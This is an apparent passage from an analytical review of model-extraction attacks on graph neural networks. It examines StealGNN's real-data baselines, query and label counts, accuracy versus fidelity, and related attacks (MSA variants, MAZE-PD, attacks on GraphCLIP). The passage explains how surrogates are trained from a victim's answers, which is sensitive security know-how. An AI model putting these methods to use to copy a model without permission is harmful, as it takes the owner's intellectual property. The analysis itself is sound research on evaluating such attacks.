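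The horizontal axis shows the percentage of real training data. This could mean that Zhuang and colleagues removed whole nodes, edges, or only the victim model's outputs for some nodes, which would leave quite different amounts of information at 50%.

If they removed nodes from a graph at random, keeping half of the nodes would keep only about a quarter of the edges, because an edge survives only if both of its nodes do. If they started from the full Cora graph, about 1,240 papers and 1,270 citations would remain, and the average paper would have 2 citation links instead of 4. The surrogate would lose both training examples and context.

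Removing only labels would still let the surrogate use every node's features and edges in message passing. A crossing point of 50% would then mean that the attacker needs half of the labels but all of the real features and edges, so it would be a poor measure of how much real data the generated graphs replace. Removing only edges would also be misleading, because the attacker would keep all the real features even at 0%.

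It also isn't clear what 100% includes. If it means only Cora's 140 labelled papers and the citations among them, there are hardly any citations to remove. Cora has 5,069 citations among 2,485 papers, so 140 papers drawn at random would have only about 16 citations among them, and a random 70 of those would have about 4. The real-data surrogate would then learn mostly from isolated nodes, much like StealGNN's own attack with self-loops.

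The percentages also correspond to very different amounts of data. This table counts labelled nodes only:

| Dataset | Labelled nodes at 100% | As a share of the whole graph | Nodes at a crossing point of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 5.6% | 126 |
| Pubmed | 60 | 0.3% | 54 |
| Amazon Computers | 200 | 1.5% | 180 |
| OGB-Arxiv | about 90,000 | 53% | about 81,000 |

An attacker may find it easy to collect 54 papers but difficult to collect 81,000. If the attacker also needs the rest of the graph to supply neighbours, they would have to collect more data than the percentage indicates.

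The split matters for the same reason. When 60% of the nodes are used for training, Cora's training set has about 1,490 papers, and the original 140 would be only 9% of it. Zhuang and colleagues report no real-data baseline for that split, so their results don't show whether the crossing point would move.

With so few labelled nodes, the low end of the curve also depends on how they were sampled, which the paper doesn't describe. If Zhuang and colleagues drew the 6 Pubmed papers at the 10% mark without regard to class, there was a 23% chance that the surrogate had no examples of at least one of the three classes. Drawing equally from each class would avoid this and probably make the curve rise earlier.

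The number of answers from the victim presumably grows with the amount of real data. A surrogate trained on half of Cora's labelled papers learns from 70 answers, while the data-free surrogate learns from answers for 125,000 generated nodes at every point on the plot. The two surrogates compared at the crossing point therefore differ greatly in the number of answers, as well as in the amount of real data.

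### Do generated graphs fill the remainder?

With 30% real data, the surrogate might train on that 30% alone, or Zhuang and colleagues might have added generated graphs to make up the missing 70%. The caption describes the red curve as the result of gradually increasing the percentage of real data used for extraction. That description and the idea of a crossing point both suggest that the surrogate trains on real data alone.

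If generated graphs filled the remainder, the point at 0% real data would be the data-free attack itself, so the curve would start on the line. It could cross the line again at a substantial percentage only if smaller amounts of real data made the surrogate worse. This is possible, but no such claim appears in the paper.

The discussion of the results nonetheless seems to describe a mixture of real and generated graphs. Zhuang and colleagues write that as the share of real data falls, the generated graphs become increasingly essential in compensating for the lack of it. That explanation would not apply if the surrogates on the red curve were trained on real data alone, because their training would include no generated graphs.

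The straight-line estimates above assume that only real data is used, and they use the random-graph baseline in place of the unknown value at 0%. They wouldn't apply to a curve that starts on the line.

### What changes with fidelity?

The plots show accuracy, but an attacker preparing adversarial examples cares more about fidelity. The paper also reports fidelity at 100% real data, so the same straight-line calculation is possible for a GCN victim and Type III with learned edges:

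| Dataset | Type III minus real data in fidelity, in points | Crossing point for accuracy | Crossing point for fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +0.95 | None | None |
| Pubmed | −2.81 | 99% | 87% |
| OGB-Arxiv | −5.12 | 95% | 70% |
| Amazon Computers | −3.70 | 67% | 84% |

When measured by fidelity instead of accuracy, the lowest crossing point is on OGB-Arxiv, not Amazon Computers. On OGB-Arxiv, real data brought the surrogate's predictions much closer to the victim's but hardly closer to the true labels. On Amazon Computers, the predictions of the surrogate trained on real data differed from the victim's on 12.7% of the products, but its accuracy was only 1.1 points lower, so it was right in almost as many of those cases as the victim was. Real data therefore has a larger advantage in accuracy than in fidelity on Amazon Computers.

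On Cora, the evidence is firmer for fidelity, where the generated graphs lead by 0.95 points, about seven times the standard error of that difference. If fidelity keeps rising with more real data, then probably no amount of the real training data gives the same fidelity as the generated graphs.

Measuring fidelity may also give a more precise crossing point, because fidelity can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. Between half and all of the query budget, the Attack-0 surrogate of Zhao and colleagues gained 0.9 points of accuracy but 2.7 points of fidelity, from 89.7% to 92.4%. An error of 0.7 points would move a crossing in that range by 39% of the full query budget on the accuracy curve and by 13% on the fidelity curve.

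Whether there is a crossing at all can also depend on whether the measure is accuracy or fidelity. In the same benchmark, the data-free attack with 80.6% accuracy crosses the Attack-0 accuracy curve at 45% of the budget. Its fidelity was 96.8%, higher than Attack-0 achieved with the full budget.

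## Does the accuracy curve show that generated graphs transfer the victim's knowledge?

Zhuang and colleagues use the real-data curve to find the crossing point, and also to argue that the generated graphs "effectively capture and transfer valuable information from the victim model". They reason that a surrogate becomes less accurate as the attacker has less real data, while the data-free attack stays accurate with none.

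The falling curve is weak evidence that generated graphs transfer the victim's knowledge, because it would look the same without any generated graphs. A surrogate trained on 14 papers is usually less accurate than one trained on 140. The surrogates on the curve also learn from the victim's answers, so the plot compares two kinds of query that both transfer the victim's knowledge.

The conclusion also combines three claims:

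- The victim's answers to generated graphs contain enough information to train an accurate surrogate.
- Training the generator produces better queries than leaving it untrained.
- The queries work because their edges resemble those of real graphs.

Each plot shows only the accuracy of the finished attack, so we can't use the curve to tell these claims apart. Other experiments in the same paper let us do so, at least partly.

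### The victim's answers

The claim about the victim's answers is the easiest to accept. A generated graph starts as random numbers, and the attacker has no true labels. A surrogate that guessed at random among Cora's seven classes would be right about 14% of the time, but the Type III surrogate reached 81.28%. It could only have learned from the victim which features go with which class. The test graph's real edges and features help a surrogate that has already learned something, but they don't reveal the classes.

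For the same reason, fidelity is better evidence of copying here than in Wu and colleagues' Attack-3, whose surrogate learned from true labels and never queried the victim. The random-graph baseline had similar fidelity on Cora (81.8% for a GCN victim), but its surrogate had no true labels, so it must have learned that agreement from the victim.

### What does training the generator add?

The table compares 2024 results for the random-graph baseline, which uses an untrained generator, and the Type III attack with learned edges. The victim is again a GCN in the inductive setting. The "share" column is the baseline's lead over guessing divided by Type III's.

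| Dataset | Guessing | Random graphs | Type III | Gap in points | Standard error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14.3% | 69.83% | 81.28% | 11.5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Pubmed | 33.3% | 62.78% | 76.85% | 14.1 | 1.1 | 68% |
| Amazon Computers | 10.0% | 51.14% | 70.21% | 19.1 | 2.8 | 68% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 2.5% | 49.73% | 62.87% | 13.1 | 4.2 | 78% |

Untrained queries therefore already transfer a lot of the victim's knowledge. The shares are probably too high, though, because a model that always predicts the most common class would usually beat random guessing. If that class made up 40% of the products in Amazon Computers, the share for that dataset would be 37% instead of 68%.

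The gap is an estimate of how much the generator's training contributes. Across all three victims and four datasets, it ranges from 8.7 points (GraphSAGE on OGB-Arxiv) to 21.2 points (GraphSAGE on Cora). For the GCN victim in the transductive setting, it is 12 to 16 points.

In one link-prediction experiment, random graphs seem to have transferred almost none of the victim's knowledge. For the GAT victim on Pubmed, the random-graph baseline was 50.21% accurate, which is about what random guessing would achieve if the test set had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. The Type III surrogate reached 66.25%.

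Some of the gap could come from something other than better queries, because Type III averages two surrogates and uses an extra denoising task to learn its edges. But Type II with self-loops does neither, and it beat the random-graph baseline by 10 to 18 points for the GCN victim. So neither the second surrogate nor the denoising task can account for most of the gap.

The edges are harder to rule out, because Zhuang and colleagues don't say how they connected the nodes of their random graphs. Their threshold experiments showed that dense generated graphs make worse surrogates, so the edges could have lowered the baseline's accuracy as well as the untrained features. Testing an untrained generator with only self-loops would separate the two effects, but they don't report that experiment. The generator's very low published learning rate also remains unexplained.

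Zhuang and colleagues attribute the poor results of random graphs to their distance from the real training data. But StealGNN trains its generator to make models disagree, not to imitate real data.

Another possibility is that the victim assigned most of the random nodes to a few classes. The information in a hard label is, on average, at most

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} q_k \log_2 q_k \ \text{bits},$$

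where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of nodes that the victim puts in class *k*. With Cora's seven classes, *H* is 2.81 bits if the classes are equally common. If 90% of the nodes fall into one class and the rest are spread evenly over the other six, it is only 0.73 bits. The starting weights would determine which classes are common, and this could explain why the baseline varied so much between runs. On OGB-Arxiv, its standard deviation was 9.37 points, compared with 0.32 for Type III. The paper doesn't report how often the victim predicted each class, so this remains a guess, though it would be easy to check.

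### Do the generated edges matter?

If the surrogate needed realistic edges, the self-loop attack, in which no two nodes are linked, should do much worse than the one with learned edges. The table shows how many points of accuracy the learned edges added in the Type III attack:

| Victim | Cora | Pubmed | Amazon Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | +0.56 | +0.50 | +3.08 | +0.54 |
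| GCN | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.10 | +0.81 |
| GraphSAGE | −0.01 | +0.03 | +1.53 | −0.06 |

On Cora, the self-loop surrogate was within about half a point of the surrogate with learned edges for all three victims. This is strong evidence against the third claim on that dataset. The GraphSAGE result is the most surprising because isolated nodes provide so little information about that victim.

Learned edges also help little in link prediction, even though the task is to predict edges. Across nine combinations of victim and dataset, they never improved the Type III surrogate by more than 1.25 points, and they made it slightly worse for the GAT victim on Pubmed.

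One likely reason is that the surrogate still gets real edges during testing. *Graph Neural Networks are Inherently Good Generalizers* (2022) studies networks that train without message passing and use it only at test time. On Cora, ordinary networks and GNNs both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the models that used message passing in testing were significantly more accurate on new nodes. A GCN surrogate trained on self-loops similarly learns as an ordinary network and then classifies papers with their real citations.

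Message passing can even hide a surrogate's mistakes. Suppose the victim assigns class 1 to values above 0.5, but the surrogate has learned a boundary of 0.55. The two models disagree about an isolated paper with a value of 0.52. If that paper has two neighbours with values of 0.7 and 0.8, a layer that averages all three gives

$$\frac{0.52 + 0.7 + 0.8}{3} \approx 0.67,$$

and both models choose class 1. This works when neighbours tend to belong to the same class, as they do in Cora. The surrogate's boundary is still wrong, but fewer test papers fall between the two boundaries.

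Amazon Computers is the exception. For the GAT victim, learned edges added 3.1 points of accuracy to the Type III attack and 5.4 to the Type I attack. Fidelity rose more, by 5.6 and 8.0 points, respectively. So edges can help, but this doesn't show that they need to be realistic, since StealGNN doesn't train its learned edges to resemble real purchases. In the transductive setting, the Type III advantage for the same victim and dataset was only 0.2 points.

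### How many answers does each attack use?

The horizontal axis of the plots gives the percentage of real data, but the number of answers from the victim matters too. A literal reading of the algorithm that Zhuang and colleagues published, with a query budget of 100 rounds, two generator updates and five surrogate updates per round, and 250 nodes per graph, gives these totals:

| Attack | Graphs per round for the generator | Graphs per round for the surrogate | Node labels in 100 rounds |
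|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5 | 100 × 11 × 250 = 275,000 |
| Type II | 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 | 100 × 7 × 250 = 175,000 |
| Type III | 0 | 5 | 100 × 5 × 250 = 125,000 |

The calculation assumes that every update uses a new graph and that the victim labels all 250 nodes. The 3 in the first row stands for a graph and its two altered copies.

The Type III total is the least certain because the published algorithm includes a generator update before the one based on disagreement between the surrogates, and doesn't clearly exclude Type III from that earlier update. If the earlier update also used the victim's labels, Type III would need 175,000 labels, like Type II.

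At the lowest plausible reading, the attacker sends 100 graphs in total. That would still give the attacker 25,000 labels, 179 times the 140 labelled papers in Cora's training set.

If the real-data surrogate gets one answer per labelled node, the numbers of answers compare as follows:

| Dataset | Answers with all real data | Type III answers per real-data answer | Same ratio with 10% real data |
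|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 893 | 8,929 |
| Pubmed | 60 | 2,083 | 20,833 |
| Amazon Computers | 200 | 625 | 6,250 |
| OGB-Arxiv | about 90,000 | 1.4 | 14 |

Moving left along the axis therefore removes answers as well as real data. If a surrogate trained on 10% of Cora's labelled papers does badly, the curve doesn't show whether the cause is having so few papers, having only 14 answers, or both.

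The imbalance would be smaller if the attacker submitted the entire Cora graph and used the victim's answer for every node. That would give 2,485 answers, and Type III would have about 50 times as many.

These counts make the real data look far more valuable per answer. On Cora, a surrogate reached 81.09% accuracy with 140 answers about real papers, and 81.28% with 125,000 answers about generated nodes. At 2.81 bits per answer, the 140 answers contain at most 393 bits of information about the victim. This small amount suggests that much of the surrogate's accuracy came from the real features, from which it could learn which combinations of words occur in papers.

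OGB-Arxiv comes closest to an equal comparison. The Type III surrogate had 1.4 times as many answers as the real-data baseline but was less accurate for all three victims, by 0.6 points for GCN, 1.6 for GAT and 6.8 for GraphSAGE. This suggests that a generated node is somewhat less useful than a real one, but a single dataset with unusually weak victims isn't enough to establish this.

The attack is still just as much of a threat if labels are cheap. An attacker with no real data may be willing to collect 125,000 labels instead. Image attacks also use many queries in place of real data. Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries on a CIFAR-10 victim, although the dataset has only 50,000 training images. A provider could make this approach unattractive by charging for each label or limiting the number of requests.

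The counts also help in comparing StealGNN's three types. Truong and colleagues calculate the share of queries that directly train the surrogate as

$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S + (m+1)\,n_G},$$

where *n<sub>S</sub>* and *n<sub>G</sub>* are the numbers of surrogate and generator updates per round, and *m* is the number of random directions. For StealGNN's Type I, this is 5/(5 + 3 × 2), or 45%. The equivalent shares are 71% for Type II and 100% for Type III.

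All three types therefore train their surrogates on the same 125,000 labels, and Type I uses another 150,000 to guide its generator. The extra labels didn't seem to help on Cora, where the three surrogates with learned edges were 80.9%, 81.1% and 81.3% accurate for the GCN victim. Using more queries to estimate the generator's gradient didn't help in Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments either. Their attack needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one random direction per estimate and 20 million with ten.

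### What happens when the queries are unlike the victim's data?

Some queries are much more useful than others, so counting answers isn't enough. Truong and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking a CIFAR-10 image classifier that was 95.5% accurate, using images from other public datasets as queries.

| Images used as queries | What they show | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of other objects | 93.5% |
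| SVHN | Photographs of house numbers | at most 66.6% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | at most 37.2% |

The two CIFAR datasets come from the same larger collection of photographs, which probably explains why CIFAR-100 worked so well. The SVHN and MNIST figures are the best Truong and colleagues got with any of the settings they tried.

The datasets differ in many ways at once, so they also ran a more gradual test. They blended each CIFAR-10 image *x<sub>t</sub>* with an image *x<sub>s</sub>* from SVHN or MNIST:

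$$x_{\text{in}} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s.$$

At *λ* = 0 the query is the original CIFAR-10 image, and at *λ* = 1 it comes entirely from the other dataset. A pixel that is 0.8 in the first image and 0.4 in the second is 0.7 at *λ* = 0.25. The surrogate's accuracy fell as the queries moved away from CIFAR-10.

The same victim answered every query in these results, but the surrogates' accuracy ranged from 37% to 93%, so having the victim's answers is not enough to make a surrogate accurate. The answers are useful only if the queries bring out distinctions that matter on the test data.

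A surrogate's accuracy also depends on how hard the task is. When Truong and colleagues attacked an SVHN victim with random images, the surrogate reached 87% of the victim's accuracy. StealGNN's random-graph baseline also reached 87% of the GCN victim's accuracy on Cora, but only 63% on Amazon Computers. Cora may be easy to copy even with unnatural queries. In that case, success on Cora would be weak evidence of success on harder graphs.

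However, Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with a trained generator and no photographs, well above the 66.6% they got with real photographs of house numbers, so the image results don't show that queries have to look real. They support the idea that training a generator can improve the queries even if the queries never resemble the victim's data. But the generator had 20 million queries, so the comparison may be as unequal as the one in StealGNN's plots.

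### Which controls are missing?

Three additional experiments would make the real-data curve much easier to interpret.

One way to compare the attack with the real-data baseline is to give both the same number of labels. On OGB-Arxiv, stopping the Type III attack after 72 rounds would give it 72 × 5 × 250 = 90,000 labels, the same number as the baseline. On Cora, 140 labels wouldn't cover even one generated graph of 250 nodes, so the attack would probably fail. It would be more informative to plot accuracy against the number of labels for both kinds of query, or to give every attack the same nominal query budget, as Zhao and colleagues do in their benchmark.

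An attacker with only 14 of Cora's labelled papers could make more than 14 queries by augmenting this real data. They could hide some words in each paper, add others, combine two papers or change the citations, then ask the victim to label every new version. About 8,900 versions of each paper would use as many answers as Type III. DeFazio and Ramesh's attack similarly rewrote the papers in one small neighbourhood.

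If 14 papers and many altered versions of them matched the data-free attack, the curve's low accuracy at 10% would come mostly from having too few answers from the victim. The generated graphs would then replace much less real data than the crossing point suggests. If adding the altered versions did no better than using the original 14 alone, the case for StealGNN's generator would be stronger.

An attacker with no data like the victim's could still download a public graph from another domain and use it for queries. This would be the graph version of querying a CIFAR-10 victim with images of house numbers. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) includes such an attack on large models pretrained on many graphs.

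The victims in StealGNN's experiments are harder to query with another dataset's papers, because each victim accepts a fixed number of features. Pubmed's papers have 500 features and a Cora victim takes 1,433, so the attacker would have to add 933 columns or convert the features in some other way. The same column would also stand for different words in the two datasets. A simpler control would be to invent papers by setting a few randomly chosen words to 1 and the rest to 0. If these papers worked as well as StealGNN's queries, the attacker wouldn't need a trained generator.

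## What does a little real data add to generated graphs?

An attacker who holds a few real graphs can alter them to get more queries, pair real edges with generated features or generated edges with real features, or use real examples to train the generator. Researchers have tried all three, and the reported benefit ranges from nothing to a 24-fold reduction in queries. But few of the experiments change only the amount of real data.

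### Altering a few real graphs

*Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks on GNNs for graph classification, a task StealGNN's experiments don't cover. The attacker gets only hard labels from the model and holds 10% of the real graphs, or 1% for the largest dataset.

| Dataset | What the victim predicts | Graphs | Classes | Real graphs held | Total queries |
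|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | Enzyme class of a protein | 600 | 6 | 60 (10%) | 1,260 |
| COIL-DEL | Object in a photograph, converted to a graph | 3,900 | 100 | 390 (10%) | 8,190 |
| NCI1 | Effect of a compound on lung cancer cells | 4,110 | 2 | 411 (10%) | 8,631 |
| TRIANGLES | Number of triangles in a graph | 45,000 | 10 | 450 (1%) | 9,450 |

The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and the algorithm. The attacker queries each real graph once, then makes one altered copy of it in each of 20 rounds and queries that too. After every round, the attacker trains the surrogate on everything collected so far. The attacker has more real graphs for TRIANGLES than for any other dataset, even though the percentage is 1% rather than 10%.

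The first of the three attacks, MSA-AU, adds or removes edges to make the surrogate less certain of its prediction. One of its measures of uncertainty is the margin between the surrogate's two most likely classes, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>:

$$U(g) = P(y_2 \mid g) - P(y_1 \mid g).$$

This is 0 if the two classes tie and negative otherwise. For example, a graph could have three nodes, *a*, *b* and *c*, with features 0, 0.9 and 0.9, and a single edge *a*–*b*. Suppose the surrogate averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours, then averages the three results to get the probability of class 1.

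| Change | *a* | *b* | *c* | Probability of class 1 | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Remove *a*–*b* | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Add *b*–*c* | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Add *a*–*c* | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding *a*–*c* raises the uncertainty most, so the attacker queries the victim with that version. The surrogate gives both classes the same probability for it, and the victim's answer shows which way to move the surrogate's boundary.

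Larger graphs have too many possible flips to try one by one, so MSA-AU uses the surrogate's gradient to estimate the effect of changing each entry of the adjacency matrix, and makes the most promising flips first. It stops after flipping 5% of the entries, or sooner if the prediction for the graph becomes uncertain enough or the graph's statistics change too much. For example, the degree distribution (how many edges the nodes have) may shift by at most 0.05. The published pseudocode uses the victim to compute the uncertainty for this stopping rule. An attacker who gets only hard labels can't do that, so the pseudocode should probably use the surrogate.

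Five percent of the entries in an adjacency matrix can be a lot of edges. An average COIL-DEL graph has about 22 nodes and 54 edges, so its matrix has roughly 460 entries. Five percent of those is 23 entries, or about 11 edges, a fifth of the number in the graph.

MSA-AU's queries become repetitive. Once the surrogate has nearly stopped changing, the same real graph leads to almost the same altered copy in every round. MSA-AD avoids this by ignoring the surrogate. It picks two real graphs, takes a connected cluster of 10% of the nodes from each, and swaps the clusters' edges and features. PageRank, the importance score that CEGA also uses, determines which node replaces which. MSA-AD never uses the same pair of graphs twice.

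In COIL-DEL, 10% of a graph's nodes is about two nodes. Two connected nodes always have one edge between them, so exchanging one pair for another changes only the features. The published statistics fit this, since MSA-AD changed the number of triangles by only 0.02 per graph on average, compared with 4.1 for MSA-AU. On this dataset, MSA-AD seems mostly to mix real features.

The third attack, MSA-AUD, exchanges clusters first and then flips edges.

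### How much of the gain comes from more queries?

Zhu and colleagues report fidelity, averaged over five runs. These are the results for a GCN victim and a GCN surrogate:

| Queries | ENZYMES | COIL-DEL | NCI1 | TRIANGLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs only | 76.0% | 21.1% | 91.1% | 42.5% |
| Real and random graphs | 85.0% | 47.1% | 93.5% | 64.7% |
| JbDA | 84.0% | 51.5% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
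| T-RND | 82.7% | 48.9% | 94.4% | 69.6% |
| MSA-AU | 85.4% | 61.6% | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| MSA-AD | 89.0% | 69.1% | 96.3% | 69.3% |
| MSA-AUD | 89.2% | 72.1% | 96.9% | 71.4% |

Zhu and colleagues adapted JbDA and T-RND, two older attacks on image models, to graphs. Both alter real examples by following the surrogate's gradient, JbDA in one step and T-RND in several smaller ones.

The attacker in the first row gets one answer per real graph, while MSA-AUD gets 21. The attacker that adds random graphs makes as many queries as MSA-AUD, so comparing the three separates the effect of extra queries from that of careful alteration. On COIL-DEL, adding random graphs raised fidelity by 26 points, and MSA-AUD raised it by another 25. On TRIANGLES, random graphs alone provided about three quarters of MSA-AUD's gain. Careful alteration mattered more for the other two victims, GraphSAGE and GIN, where MSA-AUD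 led random graphs by 9 to 25 points.

All of the attackers in the table start from the same real graphs. The random graphs follow the distribution of the real ones, and the surrogate trains on the real ones too. The experiment therefore measures what generated variations add to a little real data. It can't show how much the real data adds to generated graphs, because no attacker uses generated graphs alone.

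It also resembles a control that StealGNN's real-data curve lacks, in which an attacker makes many altered versions of a few real papers. With the same 390 COIL-DEL graphs, adding altered copies and extra queries raised fidelity from 21% to 72%.

Zhu and colleagues plot fidelity against the number of queries but don't give the values. They say every attack on a GraphSAGE victim improved by more than 20% in the first four rounds, with smaller gains after that. MSA-AU initially kept up with MSA-AUD and then fell behind, as one would expect if its later queries were repetitive.

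Staying close to the real graphs may do more to hide the attack than to improve the surrogate. MSA-AU's fidelity rose almost in proportion to the number of edges it changed. For a GCN victim, a detector could distinguish the three attacks' graphs from real ones with only 50% to 53% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

All of these results are for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture. On COIL-DEL, MSA-AUD's fidelity to a GraphSAGE victim fell from 66.2% with a GraphSAGE surrogate to 28.7% with a GCN surrogate. That 37.5-point drop is more than twice MSA-AUD's lead over random graphs for the same victim. StealGNN's GCN surrogates had no comparable problem with GraphSAGE victims on Cora, although that was a different task.

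### Making half of StealGNN's input real

Zhuang and colleagues tested this more directly for node classification. They gave StealGNN either the real edges or the real features, had it generate the other, and compared the results with attacks by Wu and colleagues that use the same kind of real data.

The scores appear to be accuracies. The first and last rows of this table come from the main inductive experiments with a GCN as the victim model. StealGNN here means the Type III attack, with learned edges wherever it generates edges.

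| Attack and real data | Cora | Pubmed | Amazon Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealGNN, nothing real | 81.28% | 76.85% | 70.21% | 62.87% |
| StealGNN, real edges | 80.49% | 77.03% | 74.52% | 62.28% |
| Wu and colleagues, real edges | 79.80% | 73.65% | 70.88% | 56.35% |
| StealGNN, real features | 80.95% | 76.86% | 72.37% | 61.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, real features | 79.29% | 75.19% | 69.73% | 57.49% |
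| Real-data baseline | 81.09% | 77.06% | 79.50% | 63.51% |

StealGNN with a real half beat Wu and colleagues' attacks in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. Zhuang and colleagues take this as evidence that their framework is also better when some real data is available. But StealGNN already beat those attacks in seven of the eight comparisons without any real data, so most of its lead can't come from making better use of the real half. The lead more likely comes from the large number of labels StealGNN collects.

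Using real edges or real features clearly helped only on Amazon Computers, where real edges added 4.3 points and real features added 2.2, closing 46% and 23% of the gap to the real-data baseline. On Pubmed, neither made a noticeable difference. On Cora and OGB-Arxiv, surrogates with real edges or real features were 0.3 to 1.2 points worse than those with neither.

A mismatch between the real and generated parts of the graph could explain why real data didn't help. Linked papers tend to have similar features, but if the attacker puts generated features on real edges, linked nodes may have nothing in common, and message passing then averages unrelated values. The Amazon Computers result fits the earlier suspicion that StealGNN's sparse graphs are a poor substitute for this dense network. It is also the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found on their three citation networks, where features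 were more useful than edges.

One reason to treat these differences with caution is that Zhuang and colleagues don't name the victim's architecture for the half-real test. It is unlikely to be GAT, because their GAT victim was only 54.7% accurate on OGB-Arxiv, well below the half-real surrogates. If it was GraphSAGE, the comparable score with no real data on OGB-Arxiv would be 58.55%, and the real half would raise it by 3 to 4 points instead of lowering it by about one.

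The victim may also have returned a different number of labels. StealGNN's generated graphs have 250 nodes, but Amazon Computers has 13,381. If the attacker used all of the dataset's real edges in every query, the victim would return over 50 times as many labels per graph. The paper doesn't give the size of the half-real graphs.

### A hundred real images

The best-controlled experiment is on image classifiers. Kariyappa and colleagues extended MAZE, their data-free attack, to MAZE-PD ("partial data"), in which the attacker also has 100 random images from the victim's training data, about 0.2% of the total. The victim returns soft labels in both attacks.

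The surrogate doesn't train on the 100 images. They serve to train a third network, the critic, which learns to give real images high scores and generated ones low scores. The generator then has two goals, to make the victim and the surrogate disagree and to get a high score from the critic:

$$L_{M_G} = -\mathrm{KL}\big(M_V(x)\,\|\,M_S(x)\big) - \lambda\,R(x).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *R*(*x*) is the critic's score for the generated image *x*, and *λ* is the weight on that score, set to 10 in the experiments. Suppose one image has a divergence of 2.0 and a score of 0.1, and another has a divergence of 1.0 and a score of 0.3. Their losses are −2.0 − 1.0 = −3.0 and −1.0 − 3.0 = −4.0. Training favours the second image because its loss is lower, whereas without the critic it would favour the first.

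The generated images did come to look more like the real ones, with recognisable garments and traffic signs. At a given query budget, MAZE-PD's surrogates were also more accurate than MAZE's. MAZE reached 91% to 99% of the victim's accuracy with 30 million queries, and MAZE-PD reached 97% to 100%. The difference in queries was larger. This table shows how many each attack needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy:

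| Dataset | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12-fold |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2-fold |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24-fold |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 30 million | 10 million | 3-fold |

These reductions are rough because Kariyappa and colleagues tested only seven query budgets. On GTSRB, MAZE passed the 90% mark between 20 and 30 million queries, and MAZE-PD between 0.625 and 1.25 million, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 16-fold to 48-fold. The FashionMNIST entry also conflicts with another table in the paper, where MAZE reaches 91% of the victim's accuracy with 30 million queries.

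A hundred real images are not enough by themselves. JBDA, the image attack that Zhu and colleagues adapted as JbDA, started with that many and produced surrogates that were only 13% to 25% accurate on SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. JBDA's queries stay close to its starting images, while MAZE-PD uses its real images to improve millions of generated queries.

StealGNN's experiments don't include a critic, but one should also work for graphs with hard labels. Training the critic requires neither queries nor labels for the real examples, and its gradient doesn't pass through the victim, so it avoids the problem that hard labels cause for Type I. But a critic for graphs would have to evaluate features and edges together, and we don't know whether 100 papers would be enough to train it to recognize a realistic citation network.

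### Graph foundation models

An attacker may also have real data that is incomplete or comes from a different source. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, from November 2025, tests both cases on GraphCLIP. Graph foundation models such as GraphCLIP are trained on many graphs so that people can reuse them on new ones. GraphCLIP has a graph encoder, which turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding, and a text encoder, which does the same for a description such as "a paper about deep learning". To classify a node, it chooses the class whose description embedding is most similar to the node's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples from the new graph.

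The text encoder is public, so the attacker only has to copy the graph encoder. The victim returns embeddings, which contain far more information than hard labels, and the surrogate learns to reproduce them by minimising

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g_S(v_i) - g_V(v_i)\rVert^2,$$

where *g<sub>V</sub>* and *g<sub>S</sub>* are the victim's and the surrogate's embeddings of node *v<sub>i</sub>*.

In the attack with synthetic graphs, the attacker knows the features of 10% of the nodes in four of the five graphs that GraphCLIP trained on, and 1% in the largest, which comes to about 51,000 nodes in total. They also know the edges around those nodes. They fill in missing features by averaging those of nearby nodes, much like Attack-0 of Wu and colleagues. The resulting graphs have real edges and mostly synthetic features.

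In another attack, the attacker doesn't know which graphs GraphCLIP trained on and queries it with two shopping networks and one academic network, all public and none used in its training.

The table gives averages over seven test graphs, calculated from the published results. The surrogates are a GAT, a GCN and a small graph transformer (GPS) of the same type as the victim. The victim's average accuracy is 62.4%.

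| Graphs used for queries | GPS accuracy | GPS fidelity | GAT accuracy | GAT fidelity | GCN accuracy | GCN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs, all features | 58.1% | 85.8% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 61.8% | 80.2% |
| Training graphs, most features filled in | 61.4% | 90.4% | 61.7% | 84.2% | 62.6% | 82.2% |
| Other public graphs | 58.9% | 82.8% | 60.4% | 78.6% | 55.1% | 67.8% |

Replacing most of the real features with averages did little harm, and fidelity rose by 1 to 5 points for all three surrogates. Having less real data probably didn't cause the rise. It could have come from a difference in the number of queries or from variation between runs, as the results tables report neither. The result suggests that the missing features were easy to replace, at least for someone who had the real edges and some real features nearby.

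Using other public graphs lowered fidelity by 3 points for GPS, 4 for the GAT and 12 for the GCN. Much of the GCN's drop came from Instagram, where its fidelity fell from 81.3% to 48.6%. GraphCLIP's training data included Reddit, but none of the three replacement graphs was a social network.

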